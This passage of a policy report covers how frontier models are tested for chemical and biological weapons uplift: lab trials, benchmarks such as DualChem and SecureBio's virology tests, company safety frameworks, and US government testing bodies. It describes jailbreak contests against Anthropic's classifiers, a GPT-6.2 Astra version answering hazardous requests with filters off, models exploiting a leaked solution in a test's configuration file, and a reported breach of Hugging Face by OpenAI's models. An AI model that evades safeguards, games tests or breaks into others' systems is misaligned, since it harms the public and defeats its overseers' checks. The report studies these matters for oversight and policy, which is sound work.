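One interviewee warned against drawing broad conclusions from a single negative result. Researchers have to pick one route to a weapon for each study, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the word "uplift" implies that improvement is the expected result, which biases how people design and report studies. It recommends naming the model, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead. That wording is clumsier, but the criticism has some merit. Active Site, for example, used a one-sided test, which can show that AI helps but not that it hinders. That seems reasonable in a study of weapons risk, because a model that hinders attackers doesn't add to the risk. It would be a strange choice in a study of whether AI helps students,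 where a negative effect would matter too.

### CAISSI's draft guidance

CAISSI's November 2026 guidance on measuring uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, is an "initial public draft". Comments are open until late February, so developers and laboratories are unlikely to have a final version before the spring of 2027. The final version will be voluntary guidance on best practice.

A shared method would still be worth having. A reader who sees that a model gave "little uplift" often can't tell whether the volunteers had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked out a detailed plan. One person interviewed by the RAND-led team made this complaint about companies' reports. Agreeing on the comparison group would help most. After that, the trials described here suggest setting a rule on sample size, requiring that the task be tried on enough beginners beforehand, and keeping the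 version of the model fixed.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers run human studies on the most serious scenarios before release, where possible with government AI institutes. They would then publish scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, with the statistical uncertainty. The proposal fits CAISSI's position well. An institute that worked with several companies could use the same tasks for all of them, which no single company can do.

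### Results that arrive too late

Los Alamos published its results on o1 four months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Active Site produced a paper six months after its last day in the laboratory, which is quick for a trial of this size. By November 2026, however, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and no volunteer in either trial had used a comparable model.

The delay matters much more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a trial had found that o1 gave beginners a large advantage, people would reasonably assume that stronger models give at least as much, unless better safeguards prevented it. But a finding of little or no uplift doesn't show that stronger models would also give little. Active Site's volunteers struggled partly because the models of 2025 gave them wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology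 make far fewer of these errors. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and in December 2026 it is best read as a record of the situation in the summer of 2025.

The testing period before a model's release is too short for these trials. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the public did, and the White House's voluntary framework allows at most 30 days. Active Site's volunteers needed eight weeks in the laboratory, not counting recruitment, ethical review and analysis. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody can run such an experiment for every new model.

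Some of the delay is avoidable. A government laboratory could keep the equipment, the approved tasks and a list of willing volunteers ready, so that only the model had to change. Reusing an old comparison group, which did not use the model, could save more time, but the internet those volunteers used would be out of date, and the two groups would no longer come from a single random draw. The 527 teams in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* at least show that organisers can recruit on a large scale for a study of an unreleased model.

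Another idea from the RAND-led interviews is to learn from staged releases, in which some customers get a new model before others do. This could work well for measuring office productivity, but it is a bad fit for weapons risks because very few people try to build such weapons, those who do hide it, and they would already have the model.

As a compromise, the Los Alamos scientists propose running one or more large trials to find exactly where a model helps beginners, then turning those points into a benchmark that testers can run on every new model within hours. The benchmark would be useful only to the extent that its scores predicted people's success in the laboratory, and that relationship could weaken as models and users change. Someone would have to repeat trials with volunteers every year or two to check that a high score still meant more people succeeding.

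## Question sets that score models on dangerous knowledge

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to every model in the same way. One program sends the questions and another, often a language model, marks the replies. Testers can score a new model within hours, whereas a laboratory trial takes months. Good questions are expensive to write, but testing each extra model then costs little more than the computing time, and testers can compare its score with earlier ones. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* suggests that benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

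Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but a model can guess the answer, and a real attacker wouldn't have a list of options. Open-ended questions are more realistic but harder to mark reliably. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US and UK, recommends checking a sample of automatic marks against human ones. It also warns that designers who automate marking may be tempted to test whatever a machine can mark.

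Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. One of the best known, WMDP, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), two openly published models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, both scored about 86% on the biology questions. When several models score that high, their scores hardly show which is stronger.

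Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for questions that still distinguish between models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Many of the tasks were no longer informative, but some hard ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. The average score across all questions could therefore rise only slightly even if models improved a lot on the most worrying tasks.

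### DualChem and the agreement behind it

DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, is the first benchmark from the company's partnership with CAISSI. The two work under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets a federal laboratory do joint research with a company. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise, but it cannot pay the company.

When the partnership began in February 2025, FedScoop reported that the institute had chosen Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Developers could have Scale test a model once and then decide whether to share the results with government institutes. Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security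 to start with.

CAISSI and other government specialists advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories. Chemists then wrote 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. None of the questions is meant to be openly malicious. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could make something useful or harmful.

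Scale ran the questions on more than 30 models. The models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Even the best model has room to improve on these questions, which is no longer true of WMDP's biology questions.

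Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without help from a model and about 48% with it. That is a large gain, but Sehwag's post doesn't include the number of participants or whether the unaided ones could use the internet. If they couldn't, a search engine might have produced some of the same gain. The participants also weren't novices as the laboratory trials define them, and they only had to answer questions, not make anything.

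The people who had a model's help did no better than the average model did alone, and clearly worse than the best one. They may have had a weaker model, or may not always have recognised a correct answer. Either way, a model's own score is a poor predictor of how well people do with its help.

### Models that see the risk and answer anyway

DualChem also tested whether models recognise that a question could serve a harmful purpose. They often did, but still gave a substantive answer in most of those cases.

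Answering is not necessarily a mistake, because the questions are deliberately ambiguous and most people who ask about purification are presumably students or working chemists. More worryingly, refusals did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency".

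Part of the explanation may be that models are bad at judging how serious a risk is. Scale asked them to score the severity of dual-use scenarios and compared the scores with the judgments of experts, who had labelled examples as benign or harmful. The match was weak and varied a good deal between cases. Sehwag's post doesn't report how much the experts agreed with each other, and if they often disagreed, no model could have matched them closely.

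*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark covering several sciences, rates the severity of requests from 1 to 5. Three models first identify the substance's regulatory category, then which of four kinds of purpose the request has, from defensive work to explicit weaponisation. A fixed table converts these two answers into a severity level, so the models are not asked for an overall judgment. Their consensus matched the experts' level exactly in 91% of cases and was never more than one level off.

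The two results are compatible, because looking up a category is much easier than judging a situation. But a fixed table relies on existing regulations, so a dangerous new compound that no regulator has listed yet would get too low a score, and a clever attacker might look for such a compound.

### Outscoring the experts in virology

Private testers run benchmarks on unreleased models too. SecureBio, the organisation that later found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off its outer biology filters for the test, although the model could still refuse by itself. SecureBio used four sets of written questions:

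| Test | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virology laboratories | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

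The virology test has 322 questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, quotes the test's designers as reporting that expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, even with internet access. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 was the second model to outscore every expert who took the test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is good evidence that the model can give written advice that few people could, so someone without a virologist to consult could now get help with problems that used to require one. It is much weaker evidence that a beginner could make a virus.

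A model that scores 52% gets nearly half the questions wrong, and a beginner might not notice which answers are wrong. The virology test also leaves out openly hazardous material, so it measures skills that an attacker would need but doesn't cover the whole task. Like any written test, it cannot measure hands-on skill.

The comparison with experts is also imprecise, because SecureBio often gave each expert only some of the questions, and a score based on a few questions depends heavily on luck. In World Class Bio, one person beat GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions.

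SecureBio gives the virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, after running the questions at least ten times. A margin that small can only describe how much the score varies between runs of the same 322 questions. The margin for virology problems in general would be closer to five points, because the model might have scored higher or lower on a different 322 questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a CAISI report on the difference between accuracy on a fixed test and accuracy on all similar questions.

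Some evidence suggests that wrong written advice matters in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the volunteers' conversations with chatbots in the Active Site trial. The mid-2025 models recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, whereas a 2026 model got both right. Higher scores on written tests may well mean more help in practice, but measuring how much more would require another trial.

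Counting refusals as wrong answers can make a knowledgeable model look ignorant, while excluding refused questions can inflate its score if the remaining ones are easier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test when testers excluded refused questions, but it had refused more than 90% of the test, and the questions it answered may have been unusually easy.

A model may also provide useful help while refusing a request. In some computer-based protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 declined to help and then suggested a safer alternative that met many of the original task's requirements. A program that only counted refusals would have rated these replies as safe. SecureBio's staff also spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. They concluded that its tendency to withhold practical details probably made it less useful to novices, but that experienced people might still benefit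 from its advice on research strategy.

### Secret questions and open ones

A public benchmark's questions may end up in the text companies use to train models. A model could then score well by memorizing the answers, and the test would overstate its ability. A developer might also tune a model to a well-known test. Fenkell gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests, and said that Scale had kept DualChem's questions away from models.

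When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the answer key contains mistakes or whether the questions have much to do with weapons. For DualChem, they have to rely on Scale and its government partners. Scale builds testing systems for both governments and companies, and Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could easily repeat the exercise in other subjects. The company therefore has a commercial interest in people finding the benchmark useful, although this doesn't mean the results are wrong.

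Publishing every question and answer would be worse for some subjects. A complete set of questions about how to make a nerve agent, with a reliable answer key, would itself be a manual. DualChem's questions are less dangerous, so publishing a small sample might be a reasonable compromise. Scale could replace the published questions before the next round of testing.

Test questions are also difficult to keep secret. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so testers have to send their questions there. Unless the developer agrees not to store or study the questions, it could learn the whole test the first time anyone runs it. In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure joint computing. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research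 into running tests while the data, the model or the benchmark stays confidential. If the research succeeds, the government could test a model without showing the developer its questions, and the developer could still protect its model.

Answers can also leak during a test, even when the questions have been kept out of the training data. NIST reports that in one of CAISI's hacking tests, models found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

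NIST already runs an AI evaluation programme, which launched in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers cannot see the test data, but the first subjects are quantum science, genomics and video for public safety rather than weapons.

Openly published models are the easiest to test in secret because the government can run them on its own computers. Many of the strongest of these models are Chinese. Axios mentions CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek's models but doesn't say which subjects it covered, so it is unclear whether CAISI asked about chemistry or biology. CAISI could now use DualChem to test models on chemistry.

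### Rules for running and reporting the tests

CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies to language models in general, so a tester of weapons knowledge would still need to decide which questions matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in July. It advises testers to define what they want to measure before they start and to record every change they make to the test. It also recommends adjusting prompts when the aim is to measure a model's full ability, because a poorly worded prompt can make a capable model score poorly.

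Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers CAISI their research on the reliability of AI agents. In tests of weapons knowledge, an average score can hide differences in reliability. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right scores 50%, and so, on average, does one that gets each question right half the time. The second model could be more useful to an attacker who can ask repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

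STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose when they report the results of chemical and biological tests. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria, and a company's report on a model can earn a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The criteria include the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, the uncertainty in the score and how the developer recruited any human experts for comparison.

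Under STREAM, a developer should also give an example question, but can black out the dangerous parts. If it leaves out other sensitive details, it can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. CAISI and UK AISI would be well suited to this role, since both already see material that companies don't publish. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but they would no longer have only the developer's word.

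The standard covers only reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. Its most useful requirement is probably that developers explain which scores would change their conclusions, and whether they decided this before running the test. In a hypothetical example, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory knowledge. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to further tests.

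CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that testers should also identify the attacker, the tools the attacker already has and the obstacle the model removes. DualChem's average score of 50% does not identify any of these, and someone still has to decide what score is too high and for whom.

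## How test results enter companies' release decisions

Each company decides for itself which test results show that a model is too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who in the company decides. None of the frameworks in use in late 2026 requires a government body to test a model for CBRN risks before release.

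### What triggers stronger safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has two weapons thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to get and use a chemical or biological weapon with potentially catastrophic results. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to design and spread a new agent capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without having to recruit one of the few hundred specialists able to do so.

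For models above the lower threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and tighter security. For models above the higher threshold, equally strong protections must cover more uses.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the ASL-3 weapons protections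 among the measures Anthropic still promises regardless of its competitors.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, set thresholds for all four classes of CBRN weapons, but version 3.4 names only chemical and biological weapons. This change removes one of the best reasons for involving the government in testing. Under the older policy, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards unless it could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. The company can't legally check a model's nuclear answers against classified information, so it needed the National Nuclear Security Administration or a weapons laboratory to rule out with any confidence that the model had crossed the nuclear threshold. Anthropic can still ask for nuclear tests, but it can now apply its thresholds without them.

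Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still covers all four classes. A model reaches Google's "critical" level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. At either level, staff must develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. At the critical level they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

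OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists biology and chemistry among the categories OpenAI tracks, but not nuclear or radiological weapons.

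The High level is for models that could help novices create biological or chemical threats. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that this could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Laboratory trials suggest that the difference matters, since only about 5% of the Active Site volunteers with AI finished the core tasks. A model could double that rate and still leave about nine out of ten beginners failing.

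OpenAI's framework is also due to change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training runs as still in progress. OpenAI used the High rating again in November, for GPT-6.2, so it was apparently still using the 2025 levels.

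### Who decides, and what outsiders may see

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final release decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same risk.

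Google uses the same kind of argument more freely. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker protections, Google can treat that as evidence that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for any single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The quality of the recommendations depends on the preparedness team, which assesses the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

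Google gives the release decision to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't say who sits on it. The governance section of its safety framework is one paragraph long. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

| Company | CBRN trigger | Safeguards required | Who decides | Government testing |
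|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Serious help with known chemical or biological weapons, or with new ones | ASL-3 protections or better, covering more uses for new weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Allowed |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry | Before release for High; during development too for Critical | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Allowed |
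| Google (April 2026) | Uplift that adds significant or severe harm, in all four classes | Tested safeguards and a risk assessment; also a safety case at the critical level | An unnamed "governance function" | Allowed; Google "may engage" governments |

Google also aims to share information with the authorities if a model at the critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This could be valuable in an emergency, but an ordinary release should never lead to such a disclosure, because Google's rules forbid it to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

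Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, but they hardly apply to weapons. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its current models. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. A model could cross both weapons thresholds without triggering a review, although the trust can ask for one at any time.

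Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they have to write a public report. A government institute would easily meet the first condition, but writing a public report would be a big change for CAISI, which has published no findings on its American partners' unreleased models.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May 2025

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons, which was the threshold at the time. It had not established that the model met this threshold.

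That is a good rule when the best evidence arrives late. The Active Site results appeared nine months later, and a company that had waited for them would have released several models in the meantime.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) deals mainly with whether the new protections were strong enough. Anthropic's own policy required the model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. The company interpreted this as placing significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon, and judged that it had complied. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, for example as a duty to block every route.

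Anthropic expected an attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such an attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards for most questions on a subject. To see how hard it was to find one, Anthropic ran a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

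Fifty hours of work is enough to deter the curious, but it is a small part of a project that lasts months. The protections therefore depend heavily on noticing a successful jailbreak and blocking it quickly. Anthropic estimated that it could often do this within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers. It also paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. The contest tested earlier versions of the classifiers. The ones Anthropic put into service were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to beat.

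The company also found that jailbroken answers tended to contain less useful detail than answers from an unprotected model. They scored lower on seven of the eight questions and slightly higher on the other, 4.8 against 4.4. Contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so a patient attacker could probably have got more detail.

CAISI and UK AISI contributed to the release of Claude Opus 4 by testing the classifiers. Anthropic also used outside experts to understand how an attack might happen, but those it named were private: the consultancy Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum. No public source shows that a government finding delayed the model or led to the decision to activate ASL-3.

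### OpenAI's biology rating in 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given a product that rating. This was also a precaution, because OpenAI didn't have definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

CAISI and UK AISI were already testing OpenAI's models and safeguards at the time. But neither OpenAI nor CAISI has published the results of CAISI's tests, so outsiders can't tell whether those results supported the High rating, contradicted it or arrived too late to affect it.

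Once a company has assumed that a model is dangerous, a government test is less likely to change its decision. If CAISI had told OpenAI that GPT-5 gave novices real help, the rating would have stayed at High. Evidence that the model had reached the next level up would have raised it. Evidence that a model is harmless could in theory lower its rating, but a few weeks of testing can rarely establish that. When a model is already rated High, government testers can help most by attacking its safeguards.

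### The Astra releases in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its next model, Astra, citing test results and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed a Critical rating, the first that the company had given a model in any category. The rating required stronger safeguards, and Constantin reported that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI probably would not have accepted that expense if its framework were only for show.

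That decision concerned hacking rather than weapons. The clearest example of outside biology testing changing a model came two months later, with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio found that, with its outer filters off, an early version answered almost all the hazardous requests in one test. OpenAI supplied a corrected version within days, and SecureBio confirmed the fix before the release on 17 November.

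But SecureBio is a private organisation, and there is no equally detailed public account of a government body finding a biological or chemical fault in a named model and then confirming the fix. Even in SecureBio's case, nothing suggests that the finding delayed the release.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary AI safety accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

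The accord has four points. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, they include:

- "robust internal controls";
- an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work;
- a committee of each company's board to study the auditors' reports.

The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. For now, Trump calls it "morally binding", and news reports of its terms mention no penalty for companies that ignore it.

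Those reports also mention no role for CAISSI or any other government tester, and none of the commitments they describe names CBRN weapons. The commitments mainly address models that misbehave on their own. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies promised to stop their tools from hacking into other systems. A model could meet both standards and still help a user grow a pathogen. However, Duball describes controls that also monitor models' capabilities, and a company could choose to include biological capabilities.

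On 3 December officials met the six companies to agree on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

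The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. That gives the auditors time to learn how each company works, but it also lets the companies write the standards with a particular auditor in mind. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement about monitoring models in "critical areas". The quotation omits the words that follow, so it is unclear whether biology is one of those areas.

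The accord and the CAISSI testing agreements also cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five companies with announced testing agreements. For Meta, which has released powerful models openly, a test before release would be more useful than an audit of internal controls.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Anthropic and OpenAI need to change little to meet the accord, while companies that had less oversight in place need to change more. OpenAI already had a board committee overseeing its framework, and Anthropic already planned a yearly outside review of whether it had followed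 its own procedures.

An auditor with access to a company's files could still help with CBRN testing by reading what government testers reported before a release, checking whether the company acted on it, and telling the board. The auditor wouldn't need to be a virologist or publish anything dangerous. The reported terms neither require nor prevent this.

### Whether partnership is a real check

Supporters of these partnerships can argue that they provide an outside check on self-governance, and for safeguards they do. When a tester gets past a filter, the company's engineers can repeat the attack to confirm that it works, so the result is hard to dispute. Fixing the fault is usually inexpensive and in the company's interest. Anthropic's repairs to its classifiers are an example.

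The claim is much weaker for release decisions. Suppose CAISI concluded that a model gave novices serious help with a pathogen. The company could reply that the test was unrealistic, that its filters would stop a real attacker, or that a competitor's model was just as helpful. Any of these replies might be correct, but the company would be judging them itself, with a launch date approaching, and its framework wouldn't require it to tell anyone that CAISI disagreed.

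No government finding about CBRN risk is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. Some cases would probably not become public, since a company could delay a launch by two weeks for this reason without saying so. Companies also have an incentive to publicise faults they fixed and keep quiet about advice they rejected. The known examples are therefore a poor guide to how often companies follow testers' advice.

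Critics can argue that the partnerships lend official credibility to decisions that companies still make alone. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their work with the American and British institutes. Neither claimed that a government had approved a model, but a casual reader could easily get that impression. This risk of misunderstanding is greatest with nuclear testing, because Anthropic can truthfully say that the NNSA tested Claude, but the public cannot know whether the results were good.

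The criticism goes too far if it implies that companies use government tests as their main justification. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic defended its decision with its own threat analysis and a long list of test results, many of which outsiders can examine and dispute. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls on governments to strengthen the institutions that evaluate models before release, but OpenAI's framework doesn't make a release depend on what those institutions find.

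UK AISI can find a serious hole in a filter and the company can repair it, but the public may then mistake the repair for approval of the whole model. Companies can reduce this confusion by publishing the testers' overall conclusion in the testers' own words and explaining in writing any decision to release a model over their objections. The company would still make the final decision, but warnings would be harder to ignore.

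Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report, have 30 days to comment, and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic could extend those rules to its weapons thresholds and invite CAISI or UK AISI to do the reviewing. For the reviews to inform its decisions, it would also need to send reviewers the report earlier. At present they may receive it up to a week after the board does, and the board receives it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision.

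## The record of the public bodies

A testing partnership needs a government body that can afford the work and is free to report what it finds. CAISI had trouble with both in 2026, when it lost two directors, stopped issuing some of its reports and came under closer White House supervision. Public bodies in both countries also use or receive AI from the companies whose models their governments test, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

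### Money and staff

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap, with UK AISI having almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. The ratios are compatible because Transformer includes half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, which brings CAISSI's funding this year to about $15 million. Both ratios imply that UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million.

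CAISI's budget covers much more than biosecurity and chemical weapons. The duties NIST lists for it also include writing guidelines, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, tracking international competition and opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology. The share spent on biosecurity and chemical weapons isn't public. A bill that a House committee took up in June would have raised the total budget only to $20 million.

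CAISI's budget understates the resources the government has for testing AI for weapons risks. Through the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI can draw on scientists and laboratories that other agencies pay for, and the NNSA presumably pays for the nuclear risk tests. A small budget also limits the use of question sets such as DualChem less than it limits laboratory trials. A trial like Active Site's would probably cost a large part of $10 million if CAISI had to pay for it alone.

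Transformer reports that CAISI is widely credited with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But the centre is small and depends heavily on a few people, and ABC News reports that some staff have left.

It is hard to tell how much the shortage of money affects the results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But in 2025 the two institutes divided the work on OpenAI's models, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards. If they still divide the work that way, UK AISI would find most of the weaknesses whatever the budgets were.

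Other American agencies have lost capacity too. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. CISA is one of the three bodies responsible for the classified hacking tests under the June 2026 order. The cuts make it less likely that the agencies could easily add biology to those tests, though they don't directly weaken CBRN testing, because CISA works on cybersecurity.

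### Two directors in one year

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director of CAISI and lost the job four days later. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

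It is reasonable to be cautious about hiring a director from a company that the centre tests, but giving up the shares removed the most obvious financial conflict. Christiano also came from a leading AI company and was still at CAISI that summer, which suggests that the objection was to Anthropic in particular. Most people who understand these models well have worked for a company that builds them, so a rule against hiring from industry would leave CAISI with few candidates.

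The next director, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. He left in July after three months, as a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

Accounts of Fall's departure differ. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that Fall had resigned, but in the same letter cited press reports that the White House had ousted both directors. The Commerce Department confirmed only that Fall was stepping down.

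The turnover doesn't seem to have stopped the testing. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in the summer that it was testing models and doing research as before. A permanent director matters more when a company disputes a result or another agency has to take a warning seriously. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to deal with either.

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

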